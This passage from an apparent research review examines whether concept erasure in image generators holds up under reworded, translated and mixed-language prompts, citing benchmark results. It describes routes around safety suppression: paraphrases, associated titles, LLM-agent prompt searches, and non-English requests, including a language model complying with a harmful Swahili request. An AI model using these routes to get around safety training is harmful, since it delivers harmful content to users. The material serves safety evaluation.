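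The reverse experiment, using AlignGuard's kind of training on objects, is missing. Each pair could show the same street with and without a vehicle, covering twenty kinds of vehicle but leaving out bicycles. A mild picture of a street can include a bicycle, so a general preference for mild pictures couldn't produce a good score. If the generator stopped producing bicycles but still produced horses, broad training on pairs would have taught it something about vehicles in general. If it still produced bicycles, AlignGuard's success with new harms would look much more like a general preference for mild pictures.

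## Does suppression survive a reworded prompt?

If a generator stops drawing buses but still draws bicycles, that may simply be because bicycles are a new concept. A reworded prompt describes the same picture in different words, so it tests more directly whether safety depends on the wording.

Suppose a developer has erased "dog". A user could type the synonym "hound", or describe a dog without naming it, as in "a loyal animal that wags its tail and fetches sticks". The prompt "a kennel with a lead hanging by the door" mentions only things associated with dogs, but the generator may add a dog because its training pictures often had one in such scenes. A longer prompt, such as "a brown dog asleep on a striped rug beside the fire", still contains the erased word, but among many others.

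If suppression depends on exact words, it should work only on the sleeping dog prompt. If it depends on embeddings, it should also work on "hound", less well on the description and perhaps hardly at all on the kennel. Prompts that an algorithm has optimized to defeat a particular generator instead test whether any input can bring the concept back, including strings that no ordinary user would type.

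### The Eiffel Tower under five other names

The oldest of these tests is in an appendix to the 2023 paper on ESD. Gandikota and colleagues took five phrases for the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", and erased each one with ESD-x. They then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original generator drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited generators drew it in 38 on average.

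That is a relative reduction of 52%, from training that never used the name. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and doesn't overfit to its words. The first claim seems right, since a strictly word-based edit would have left all 79 towers in the images. But about half of them did remain. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so the effect most likely spread through similar embeddings, as the formula for closed-form edits would predict.

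All five phrases also mention Paris, and Gandikota and colleagues report no count for other Paris buildings. The generators with the tower erased may also have lost some of their ability to depict the rest of the city.

In this test, the training used the description and the prompt used the name. Developers usually face the opposite case, where the training used the name and the user types a description. Gandikota and colleagues tried that too and report similar results, but they give no figures.

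### When a title brings back a style

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, give an example of an erased style returning through an associated phrase. They used SPM to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked for a painting of a starry night. The prompt didn't mention Van Gogh, but the picture came out in his style.

This example is a single picture, and its prompt isn't quite a rewording. Someone who asks for a painting of a starry night may want any night sky, but the training data pairs those words with Van Gogh's painting so often that the generator produces his style unasked. For harmful images, this may matter more than deliberate paraphrase, because users can get them without wanting them. Fuchi and Takagi cite an earlier benchmark in which an ordinary-sounding request for an oil painting produced nudity about 13% of the time.

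*The Starry Night* and Van Gogh's general style also seem to be partly separate in the generator. When Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD on the image of the painting itself, the generator stopped reproducing it, but the style hardly changed.

Fuchi and Takagi built a larger test called EraseEval, with 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts. A language model writes prompts that suggest a concept without naming it, and the test keeps only those that made the original generator draw the concept. This helps exclude prompts the generator never understood, but selecting prompts by their results also makes erasure look slightly more effective than it is. Even so, many of the generators drew the erased concept again when the prompt described it in other words.

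### From names to descriptions

The most thorough test of ordinary rewording is *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark from December 2025 that appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026. It covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and the seven harm categories of I2P. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia erased the concepts with five methods. ESD, UCE, MACE and CA, which fine-tunes the generator step by step, started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forget-Me-Not, which is similar to CA, started from version 2.1.

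For each concept, Wei and colleagues wrote prompts with the plain name and with the name joined to another word, as in "cutecat". They used ChatGPT to generate ten variants (synonyms, aliases or nicknames), five one-sentence descriptions that avoid the name, and five longer descriptions that expand on the short ones. There are no variants for celebrities or artists. They generated 30 images from each prompt and checked for the concept with a detector suited to the domain.

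Four native English speakers checked that the descriptions still conveyed the concept. They read 94 of them and picked the matching concept from five options, two of which were visually similar to the right one. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. Accuracy was 100% for objects and logos, and 79% for the short descriptions of harms.

People understood the descriptions, but the generator often failed to produce images of the concepts described. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the concept before any erasure, calculated from Wei and colleagues' scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

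| Domain | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Celebrities | 89.7 | | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Artists' styles | 67.8 | | 18.6 | 10.9 |
| Harms | 52.9 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 39.4 |
| Logos | 42.7 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 15.8 |

The celebrity descriptions cannot test erasure, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because the original generator almost never drew the right person from them. The same problem distorts the scores for artists, making erasure seem to generalize better than it does. MACE's raw erasure score is 96.4 for an artist's name and 93.1 for a long description, but the original generator already scores 89.1 on those long descriptions. Relative to the original generator, MACE removed 95% of the style for names and 37% for long descriptions.

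The next table gives relative reductions in percent, calculated the same way. The last column shows how often the generator could still draw similar concepts, as a percentage of the original rate.

| Domain and method | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description | Similar concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, ESD | 89 | 70 | 54 | 50 | 79 |
| Objects, UCE | 82 | 66 | 69 | 66 | 91 |
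| Objects, MACE | 99 | 84 | 67 | 62 | 84 |
| Styles, ESD | 97 | | 65 | 59 | 29 |
| Styles, UCE | 93 | | 55 | 45 | 44 |
| Styles, MACE | 95 | | 38 | 37 | 85 |
| Harms, ESD | 63 | 55 | 31 | 26 | 76 |
| Harms, UCE | 29 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 98 |
| Harms, MACE | 65 | 27 | 15 | 12 | 90 |

In every row, suppression was weaker when the prompt described the concept without naming it. For objects, ESD removed about half of the concept from descriptions, which is close to the Eiffel Tower result in the other direction. CA and Forget-Me-Not barely removed objects even when the prompt named them, so their results show little about rewording. Compound words made almost no difference. ESD suppressed 88% of objects under names like "cutecat", probably because the text encoder still receives the token for "cat".

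ESD suppresses objects most when the prompt names them, less when it uses a variant of the name, and least when it describes them, roughly as the embedding version of the word-based view predicts. UCE is harder to explain this way. It edits the response to a single embedding, yet it suppressed described objects better than ESD did, and it did slightly better on short descriptions than on synonyms and nicknames. The variants aren't all synonyms, though. One variant of "cat" is "kitten", which means a young cat, and ESD also suppressed "kitten" less than "cat" in EraseBench.

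### How far to trust the figures for harms

Suppression transferred least well for harms. The transfer ratio from names to long descriptions is 0.41 for ESD and 0.19 for MACE, compared with 0.56 and 0.63 for objects. If these figures are right, a developer who tests MACE only with prompts that name the harm will think it far safer than it is.

The figures cover only seven broad categories. Wei and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to keep the harm descriptions indirect and the long ones "fully safe", so some of the flagged pictures may be false alarms, which no safety training could remove. But false alarms don't explain much of the gap. If the detectors wrongly flag 10% of safe pictures, correcting for that raises ESD's ratio only from 0.41 to 0.44.

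Detector errors are a bigger worry for objects. Wei and colleagues labeled some pictures of four objects by hand and found that their detector was 97% accurate on pictures from the original generator but only 65% to 70% on those from the three erased generators. The two alternatives they tried were worse. An erased generator often draws something half-recognizable, which the detector must classify as either the object or not. A drop from 89% to 50% is probably too large to be an artifact, but the smaller differences between methods could be.

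The ESD model in this benchmark also trained for 200 steps, while Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000. A longer run might have suppressed more, possibly with more damage to other pictures.

### What wider suppression did to similar concepts

The results in the last column of the table fit the trade-off view for artists but not for objects. Among the artists, ESD suppressed descriptions best and kept only 29% of the similar styles, UCE ranked second on both measures, and MACE suppressed least and kept 85%. Among the objects, UCE had the widest suppression and also did the least damage.

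For harms, the similar concepts are harmless lookalikes, so this is one of the few tests that separately measure damage to concepts close to a real harm. ESD and MACE suppressed harms about equally when the prompt named them (63% and 65%). On long descriptions, ESD removed 26% of the harm and MACE 12%, while ESD lost 24% of the lookalikes and MACE 10%. ESD lost only 3% of unrelated objects, so its damage was concentrated near the harm. With only two methods and seven categories, this is weak evidence of a trade-off between suppressing reworded harms and preserving lookalikes. The results for objects show that a method can do better on both suppression and preservation.

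### Letting language models look for the gaps

A fixed set of prompts tests only for the weaknesses its writers thought of. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) use language models to search for weaknesses instead. In their system, STACE, agents propose a way to make the erased concept reappear, criticize the proposal, and write the code to try it. They repeat this for ten rounds, generating ten images in each and using the results in the next round.

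After 200 steps of ESD to erase ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the erased concept still appeared in 51.1% of the agents' images on average. Simply asking GPT-5 for prompts that might work gave a rate of 12.6%, so the same erasure can appear to fail four times as often depending on who writes the test prompts. The agents' rates ranged from 17% for Superman to 92% for birds, with 67% for nudity and 20% for violence.

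The agents' rates aren't comparable with EMMA's reductions, because Xue and colleagues report no rates for the original generator, and birds appear in many kinds of pictures even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. The agents also adapt to the generator they're given, and some of their strategies may not be rewordings, so the test lies somewhere between ordinary paraphrase and a deliberate attack.

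The comparison between strengths of erasure is more useful. The agents succeeded with 68% of their strategies after 200 steps of ESD and with 39% after 500. Under other methods, the rate ran from 34% for MACE to 57% for UCE and 68% for SPM, and on SDXL with 200 steps of ESD it was 32.5%. These percentages sound worse than they may be, because a strategy counts as a success if any one of its ten images shows the concept. If each image independently had a 5% chance of showing it, the strategy would succeed 40% of the time:

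$$1-0.95^{10}=0.40$$

A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of images would produce the same result with no surviving concept at all.

### Erasing a region instead of a word

One way to close any gaps left by erasing a single word is to erase related expressions too. *SAGE* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) searches for these expressions during training. It retrains only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, for 1,000 steps, and the first 200 steps are ordinary ESD training on the concept's name. Yousaf and colleagues use the name SAGE for a different method.

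After that, each step begins with a short prompt p, such as "An artwork by Van Gogh". SAGE leaves the embedding of the name alone and adjusts the embeddings of the words around it 30 times, which gives an altered prompt p̃. Write T_o for the original text encoder and T_n for the one in training. The search uses two similarities:

$$H_1=\cos\big(T_o(p),\,T_n(\tilde p)\big),\qquad H_2=\cos\big(T_o(p),\,T_o(\tilde p)\big)$$

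A high H₁ means that the altered prompt still gets roughly the embedding that used to produce a Van Gogh, so the unchanged image network will probably paint one. A low H₂ means that the original encoder placed the altered prompt far from the plain one. The search minimizes

$$-H_1+\frac{H_2}{H_1}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that early training has lowered H₁ for the plain prompt to 0.5. Its H₂ is 1 because the prompt has not been altered yet, so the loss is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. An altered prompt with H₁ = 0.8 and H₂ = 0.4 has a loss of −0.3. The search has found a distant expression that still works, and SAGE applies the ESD loss to it before looking for another.

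The search works best with both parts. When Zhu and colleagues used only H₂, which moves the prompt away from the original in any direction, nudity on I2P fell by 86%, slightly less than the 89% with plain ESD. It fell by 94% with only H₁ and by 98% with both. Variety alone evidently doesn't help much, and the useful expressions are those that still produce the concept.

SAGE reduced detections of exposed body parts from 303 to 6, while ESD reduced them to 34 and AdvUnlearn to 4. Across all seven I2P categories, SAGE lowered the share of inappropriate images from 30.3% to 2.6%, compared with 5.2% for AdvUnlearn. Many I2P prompts don't name the harm, so these results suggest that suppression may survive rewording. But Zhu and colleagues don't give separate rates for prompts that name the harm and those that don't.

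Ordinary pictures got moderately worse. FID rose from 16.70 to 19.21 (18.18 for ESD), and the CLIP score fell from 31.09 to 29.53 (30.17 for ESD). Two extra terms in the loss prevented much greater damage. One preserves the similarities among a batch of 32 harmless prompts, and the other protects the pictures for the four prompts that have drifted most. When Zhu and colleagues left both out, nudity almost disappeared, but FID rose above 66 and the CLIP score halved to about 15. They didn't test harmless pictures that resemble nudity, such as those of statues.

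SAGE was better than ESD at removing Van Gogh's style and at preserving other artists' styles. After SAGE, a classifier still recognized his style in 8% of the test pictures, against 14% for ESD, and it recognized other artists' styles 92% of the time, against 70%. Here too, prompts that included both *Starry Night* and the painter's name still produced his style in generators edited with UCE, MACE and RECE. Those three methods left Van Gogh's style recognizable in 36% to 78% of his test pictures, but Monet's in only 8% to 14%. Famous titles could explain the difference, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test them separately.

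### Training on the concept in many settings

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, take a simpler approach, which they call Diversified Unlearning and add to existing methods. An ordinary method might replace "a photo of Henry Cavill" with "a photo of a man". Theirs replaces "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" with "a photo of a man waving", and does the same for about 20 settings. With $c$ for the setting, $c_e$ for the erased concept and $c_a$ for its replacement, the main term of the loss is

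$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c+c_a)\rVert^2$$

The wave appears on both sides, so training does not push the generator to unlearn waving. A language model writes the prompts, and Pham and colleagues keep only those that reliably make the original generator draw the concept.

This doesn't work for matrix edits like UCE, which then erase the waving as well. For those, Pham and colleagues mix a 0.1% share of other embeddings into the embedding of the name.

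The table shows how the addition affects nudity and results on ordinary captions. The nudity measure is a count of exposed body parts in pictures generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. AP and ACE are two more erasure methods.

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 377 → 212 | 14.71 → 14.05 | 30.82 → 31.06 |
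| AP | 355 → 172 | 14.71 → 14.21 | 30.98 → 31.01 |
| AGE | 300 → 244 | 14.41 → 13.82 | 30.99 → 31.00 |
| UCE | 253 → 196 | 14.85 → 14.87 | 31.27 → 29.30 |
| ACE | 39 → 49 | 14.63 → 16.02 | 30.85 → 30.84 |

For ESD, AP and AGE, the wider training suppressed more and did slightly less harm to ordinary pictures, which isn't what we would expect if there were a trade-off between the two. UCE also suppressed more, but its CLIP score fell. ACE, which was already very effective, got a little worse. The pattern was similar when Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once. For celebrities who weren't erased, the resemblance score (out of 100) improved from 31.7 to 46.2 with ESD but fell from 31.4 to 24.4 with UCE.

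For Henry Cavill, moderately detailed training prompts gave the best results, and the most detailed ones weakened the erasure. Pham and colleagues explain that the scenery and other people in a long prompt dilute the part that identifies him. This dilution may also be why longer descriptions weakened suppression in Saha and colleagues' tests.

### A longer list or the thing itself

SAGE changes the embeddings around the concept's name, and Diversified Unlearning changes the setting, but both keep the name in every training prompt rather than replacing it with a description. So their gains could come largely from suppressing the name more reliably wherever it occurs.

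Pham and colleagues have one result that separates better coverage of a word from unlearning a concept. They erased the video-game character Mario with AP and scored how closely the pictures resembled him. Over test prompts of five levels of complexity, the added training lowered the score from 12.70 to 8.60, a drop of 32%. On the prompts that omit his name, it fell only 11%, from 38.13 to 33.75. If those prompts are one of the five levels, and the levels are equally large, the average for the other four, which use his name, fell from about 6.3 to 2.3, or nearly two thirds. The result comes from one character and one method, but it looks much more like better coverage of the word "Mario" than like unlearning the character.

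SAGE's results on I2P are more encouraging. But like SafeText, SAGE changes only the text encoder, so it may have learned to suppress a wide range of wordings rather than the visual harm itself. For typed prompts, that could work nearly as well, as long as it misses no harmful wordings.

A researcher could test this by training a generator to suppress a harmful concept using only its names and synonyms, then prompting it with descriptions of the concept. The original generator should understand the descriptions equally well and turn them into similar pictures, but their embeddings should lie at different distances from those of the trained wordings. If suppression weakened with distance, the generator would have learned to suppress a region of text, however large. If suppression stayed level and the generator still produced harmless lookalikes, it would more likely have learned to suppress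 the harm itself.

Methods that train on pairs of pictures, such as AlignGuard and DUO, are the best candidates for suppressing a concept equally well under direct and reworded prompts, but EMMA included neither. Testing both on EMMA would take little work because its prompts and the original generator are public.

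## Does suppression hold in other languages?

Translating a prompt is an extreme form of rewording, because nearly all the words change but the picture described stays the same. The generator may also be unable to follow prompts in the new language at all.

### What happens to a prompt in another language

Suppose a developer has erased "dog" from a generator with an English CLIP encoder, and a user asks for a dog in Hindi. CLIP has a single token for "dog", but it splits the Hindi word into fragments, some of them smaller than a letter. CLIP was trained on mostly English captions and these fragments were rare in its training data, so it had little chance to learn what they mean together. Its embedding of the Hindi word can therefore be far from that of "dog". The erasure then has almost no effect on the Hindi prompt, but the prompt also barely influences the image, so the generator draws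 something unrelated, as it would have done before the erasure.

Spanish is a harder case. Some Spanish captions probably ended up in the training data, so "perro" may produce dogs even in a generator whose developers list only English. Whether an English edit suppresses those dogs depends on how the word produces them. Leaving out everything irrelevant, we can write the embedding of "perro" as

$$p=a\,c+b\,u$$

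where $c$ is the direction of the English word "dog" and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that the image network learned to draw as dogs from Spanish captions. In the earlier example of a closed-form edit, the edit replaces 80% of $a$ and leaves $b$ alone. If "perro" works only through $a$, the edit removes the same share of the concept as it does in English. If the word works mainly through $b$, the generator goes on drawing dogs.

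A multilingual encoder makes a translated request more likely to get through. If the encoder gave every translation the same embedding, the suppression would carry over in full, because the rest of the model would receive the same input in every language. Real encoders are unlikely to match translations that closely, so a harmful request could still get through because of the remaining differences between embeddings. According to the image-based view, training the image layers should close this gap, since those layers draw the same dog whichever language the prompt is in.

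Most of the generators in safety research were built only for English. *SoS* (2026) lists which of 14 languages seven generators support. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, and FLUX support only English. Two versions of Kandinsky add Russian, and AltDiffusion, which uses the multilingual encoder XLM-R, adds nine languages, including Arabic and Chinese. None of the seven supports Hindi, Amharic, Turkish or Finnish. Some newer generators take their text input from a multilingual language model. Scale-RAE, one of the four generators in *PaMuk-Bench* (2026), uses Qwen this way.

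### Suppression in five European languages

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test so far. It used seven methods to erase 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten protected characters and similar properties, and three kinds of harmful content. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept. Moon and colleagues picked 1,000 of these at random and had a language model translate them into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

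The next table shows the unsafe rates for the three harms, averaged over the five languages, with relative reductions and transfer ratios calculated from them. AC fine-tunes the generator to draw a substitute for the concept, and SA uses techniques for training a network on tasks in sequence. All the methods except SLD add safety through training.

| Method | English | Translated | Reduction, English | Reduction, translated | Transfer ratio |
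|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 0.322 | | | |
| UCE | 0.603 | 0.248 | 7% | 23% | 3.4 |
| AC | 0.438 | 0.178 | 32% | 45% | 1.4 |
| ESD | 0.343 | 0.159 | 47% | 51% | 1.1 |
| SA | 0.327 | 0.126 | 49% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Receler | 0.272 | 0.085 | 58% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SLD | 0.339 | 0.080 | 48% | 75% | 1.6 |
| MACE | 0.344 | 0.354 | 47% | −10% | −0.2 |

The translated prompts produced half as much harm as the English ones before any erasure, so the generator evidently understood a good part of them, though not all. Six of the seven methods then removed a larger share of the harm in translation than in English. This is a surprising result for anyone who expects English safety training to stop at the border of English. (UCE's ratio of 3.4 means little, because UCE hardly suppressed these harms in English in the first place.)

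Related spellings may explain part of it. The English word "violence" is identical in French and very similar in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so CLIP may give all of them similar embeddings. The German word, "Gewalt", is spelled very differently. Clearly weaker suppression in German than in French would be good evidence for the word-based view, but an average over five languages can't show that difference.

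The generator may also have drawn the harms less graphically when it only partly understood the prompt. Safety training that only weakens a graphic scene in English might be enough to remove a milder version of the same scene. Or safety training may have made the generator worse at understanding the other languages. If ESD reduced its comprehension of those languages by a fifth and didn't affect its English, correcting for competence would lower the translated reduction from 51% to 38%, and the transfer ratio to about 0.8. A constant rate of false alarms can't explain the pattern, however, because correcting for it would make the translated results look even better.

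MACE is the exception, but its result may reflect damage to the generator rather than the language of the prompts. On ordinary English captions, its harm-erased generator scored −1.403 on ImageReward, a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, while the original scored 0.172. The detector, Q16, may not be able to reliably judge pictures from such a badly damaged generator.

Celebrities' names stay the same in all five languages, so the celebrity results show how well suppression holds when translation changes only the words around the name. The original generator drew the right celebrity slightly more often from translated prompts (68.6%) than from English ones (62.8%). ESD lowered these rates to 7.1% and 8.5%, respectively, and UCE lowered both to 0.1%. Only AC suppressed names noticeably less in translation, reducing the rate by 81% compared with 96% in English. Since the names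 were unchanged, AC's suppression must have depended partly on the English words around them.

These results are the best evidence available that suppression done in English can work in other languages, but they cover only three harms, and all five languages use the Latin alphabet. The generator is also old and was not designed for prompts in these languages.

### What an unsafe rate of zero means in Chinese

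Chinese is a much harder test for an English encoder. Leng and colleagues wrote 30 detailed English prompts covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. They translated the prompts into Chinese with Google Translate and had bilingual experts correct the translations. They again turned filters off and generated ten pictures per prompt with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, and with five unified multimodal models: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They labeled the pictures with OpenAI's Moderation API, which had agreed with human judges on 89.2% of 400 pictures in an earlier check.

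In English, the two diffusion models had average unsafe rates of 28.0% and 20.0% on these prompts. In Chinese, both models' unsafe rates were zero on every prompt. Leng and colleagues inspected the pictures and found that they were damaged or unrelated to the request, so the zeros reflect the models' inability to draw what the Chinese prompts asked for. Suppression in Chinese also can't be measured on these prompts, because calculating the relative reduction would mean dividing by a starting rate of zero.

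The unified models understood Chinese prompts and generated harmful images from them. VILA-U had an average unsafe rate of 24.3% and Janus 18.3%. Leng and colleagues describe these rates as high, which is fair compared with zero, but both are below the lowest English average among these models, 30.0%.

The drop for VILA-U and Janus was substantial. In a separate test with an image filter, VILA-U still scored 46.0% on the English prompts and Janus 37.3%. A filter can only remove pictures, so their unfiltered English rates must have been at least that high. Switching to Chinese therefore cut VILA-U's rate by at least 47% and Janus's by at least 51%. The models may have failed to understand some of the requests or drawn them more mildly. Checking this would require testing them on harmless Chinese prompts.

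The study by Leng and colleagues doesn't show whether some of the drop comes from safety training that works better in Chinese. They don't describe any safety training for the seven models or compare any model before and after it, and they attribute the differences between the two kinds of model to comprehension. Their study measures exposure, meaning how much harm a user can get from a model in Chinese. It can't show whether suppression learned in English transfers, because it doesn't establish that the models had learned any.

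Low rates of harmful output are misleading in the same way for models that read pictures and answer in text. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, PALO, gave harmful answers to 6% of harmful written questions in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, far below its rates in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO had failed to understand the Bengali and Urdu questions. Safety training would have made it refuse more often in those languages, but its refusal rates there were low too. An image generator usually gives no refusals to count, so researchers have to look at the pictures, as Leng and colleagues did.

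### Harmless training in another language

A developer who wants to sell an English-language image generator in a new market may fine-tune it on captions in the local language. Alam and colleagues tested whether safety training survives this fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the whole U-Net of 11 safety-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on harmless pictures with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, using about 5,000 picture-caption pairs per language. The pairs came from translated versions of COCO, which also supplied the pictures and captions for the English comparison.

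Afterwards, Alam and colleagues measured how much harm the generators produced from a set of harmful prompts. They describe translating the training captions but not the harmful prompts, so their analysis changes only the language of the later training. It tests whether training on harmless Hindi captions brings back harmful pictures, but not whether the generator would suppress a harmful request written in Hindi.

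Their robustness score converts the change in harm, Δ, into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

A score of 0.5 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and a lower score means harm increased. The table gives the scores for five of the methods.

| Method | English | Arabic | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.605 | 0.786 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.506 | 0.677 | 0.582 | 0.516 |
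| ESD | 0.684 | 0.227 | 0.398 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.979 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.606 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.319 | 0.045 |

Nine of the 11 methods had a lower average score after training in the four other languages than after training in English. For ESD, training on English captions made the generator slightly safer, while training on captions in any of the other languages made it less safe. ESD and UCE behaved similarly on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. One possible reason is that captions in a language the model handles poorly give the image network unfamiliar embeddings. Learning to match pictures to these embeddings may take larger weight changes, which would disturb the safety edit more.

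The increases in harm are smaller than they appear from the scores. Harm is measured from 0 to 100, and solving the formula for Δ shows that ESD's Arabic score of 0.227 corresponds to a rise of 1.2 points. AdvUnlearn's Hindi score of 0.045, one of the lowest in the analysis, corresponds to a rise of about 3.1 points from a starting level of 10.6. That is a real loss of safety, but most of the suppression would remain.

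Even these conversions are uncertain, because some of the published scores don't fit the formula. Before fine-tuning, MACE had a harm level of 0.4. If fine-tuning had removed all of it, Δ would be −0.4 and the score would be 0.60, yet MACE scored 0.979 after training in Arabic. Either the 0.4 and the 0.979 come from different prompts, or the score wasn't calculated with the published formula. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the estimated size of the effect isn't reliable.

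Developers can also teach a generator a language without changing its image network. *PaMuk-Bench* describes multilingual training that adds LoRAs only to the text encoders for three of its four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Such training would leave the weights unchanged for any suppression stored in the image network, but it might undo suppression stored in the text encoders. In both cases, the generator would get better at interpreting harmful requests in the new language. A test like Alam and colleagues' would therefore be more useful if it included harmful requests in that language, before and after the training.

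### Language models that understand without refusing

Newer image generators depend on language models, either to read the prompt or to do the whole task. If a language model can interpret a harmful request in Hausa but doesn't apply the safety training it received in English, a generator built on that model could have the same weakness.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this connection inside language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct the translations, and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. They then recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of each question as a long vector of numbers.

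The difference between a model's average vector for harmful English prompts and its average for safe ones gives what they call the English refusal direction, $r_{\text{en}}$. The same subtraction in another language gives $r_{\ell}$. The share of the English signal that survives is

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\ell}}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert^2}$$

The table shows how far harmful prompts in another language move the model along the English direction, as a percentage of how far harmful English prompts move it. These results are for the plain translations at one middle layer.

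| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Less than 10% of the signal remained in every combination except Swahili in Llama. In half of the 12 combinations the value was negative, so harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from the English direction. Cultural adaptation made little difference to these shares, which suggests that the main obstacle is the language itself.

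In many cases the models probably didn't understand the questions, which could explain the low shares. They often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced corrupted Amharic script. But native speakers who read the answers also found a case in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. In that case the model had clearly understood the request, but its English safety training had not carried over. Llama, the only model that retained much of the signal in Swahili, was also comparatively better at refusing in that language.

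The retained share has the same form as the effect of a closed-form edit on another prompt, which depends on c·p / (‖c‖² + λ), where λ is the penalty. If a generator drew images from Qwen2.5's internal vectors and an edit acted only along the English harm direction, the edit would shift the part of the vector that marks a Hausa request as harmful by about 1% of the distance it would in English. The image network could still draw the harmful content if it had learned what the rest of the vector means.

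That example is hypothetical, and a real generator might do better for several reasons. When a language model only supplies embeddings, the generator never uses its answers, so it doesn't matter whether the language model would refuse in English or Hausa. The relevant suppression is what the developer trained into the generator, and some methods put it in the image layers, which a text-only model doesn't have. A unified model could also learn from pairs of pictures. If it learned to avoid the picture itself, how the picture was requested would matter less.

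The language-model finding also has limits. Oppong and colleagues observed the vectors without changing them, so they can't show that the missing signal caused the failures to refuse. Amharic text breaks into so many fragments that its measurements may be distorted. The developers also hadn't specifically safety-trained these models in the four languages. Oppong and colleagues cite *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, a 2025 paper by Xinpeng Wang and four others, whose title states nearly the opposite result for languages that safety training did cover. Both findings could be true if the connection depends on how much the model has learned about a language, or on whether its safety training included that language. Either way, results from four African languages are weak evidence of how an image generator would handle German or Chinese.

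### Testing a generator that reads many languages

No 2026 study appears to have trained suppression into an image generator in English and then tested it in other languages. Moon and colleagues did this, but with a generator that could only partly follow prompts in those languages. Leng and colleagues used models that could follow Chinese prompts but had no known safety training. The missing experiment would train suppression in English into a generator that can follow prompts in other languages, then test it in those languages.

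AltDiffusion is an older design, but it would be a convenient place to start because it supports languages in several scripts and has the same kind of U-Net as Stable Diffusion, so ESD and DUO should need little adaptation. Using only English prompts, a researcher could train one copy with ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention weights, and another with DUO, which leaves those weights unchanged and learns from pairs of images. If suppression were weaker in Chinese than in English for the ESD-x copy but equal in both languages for the DUO copy, this would strongly favor the image-based view. If it were equal in both languages for both copies, the multilingual encoder would be the more likely explanation, because it might have given the translations nearly the same embeddings. Measuring the distance between those embeddings would test this.

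Repeating the experiment on a generator that uses Qwen would be more relevant to current products. The experiment should include languages the model handles well and some it handles poorly, with harmless prompts in each to measure comprehension. It should report results separately for words that resemble their English equivalents, because the French word "violence" is spelled the same as the English one and may be suppressed even if the training doesn't carry over to French.

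Developers of multilingual generators can best run these tests because they have the weights from before the safety training. In a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, they could usefully report the unsafe rates in each language before and after that training, with all filters off. With only a single rate for the finished service in Hindi, customers would know how much harm gets through but not how much the training reduced it.

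## Does suppression hold for dialects and mixed-language prompts?

Many people write prompts in a dialect, or put words from one language into a sentence in another. These prompts are a more precise test of suppression than full translations, because the generator can still interpret most of the sentence.

Suppose a developer has erased "dog" from an image generator, and a Hindi speaker asks for "a kutta asleep on the sofa", using the Hindi word for dog in Latin letters. If the whole prompt were in Hindi and the generator drew an empty field, it might have failed to process any of the words. With the mixed prompt, a sofa in the picture shows that the generator processed the rest of the sentence, and whatever is lying on it shows how the generator interpreted "kutta". If the original generator draws a dog and the edited one doesn't, the suppression has reached a word the developer never listed.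 If both draw a dog, the suppression hasn't reached that word. If neither does, the generator doesn't associate "kutta" with dogs, so the prompt can't test suppression.

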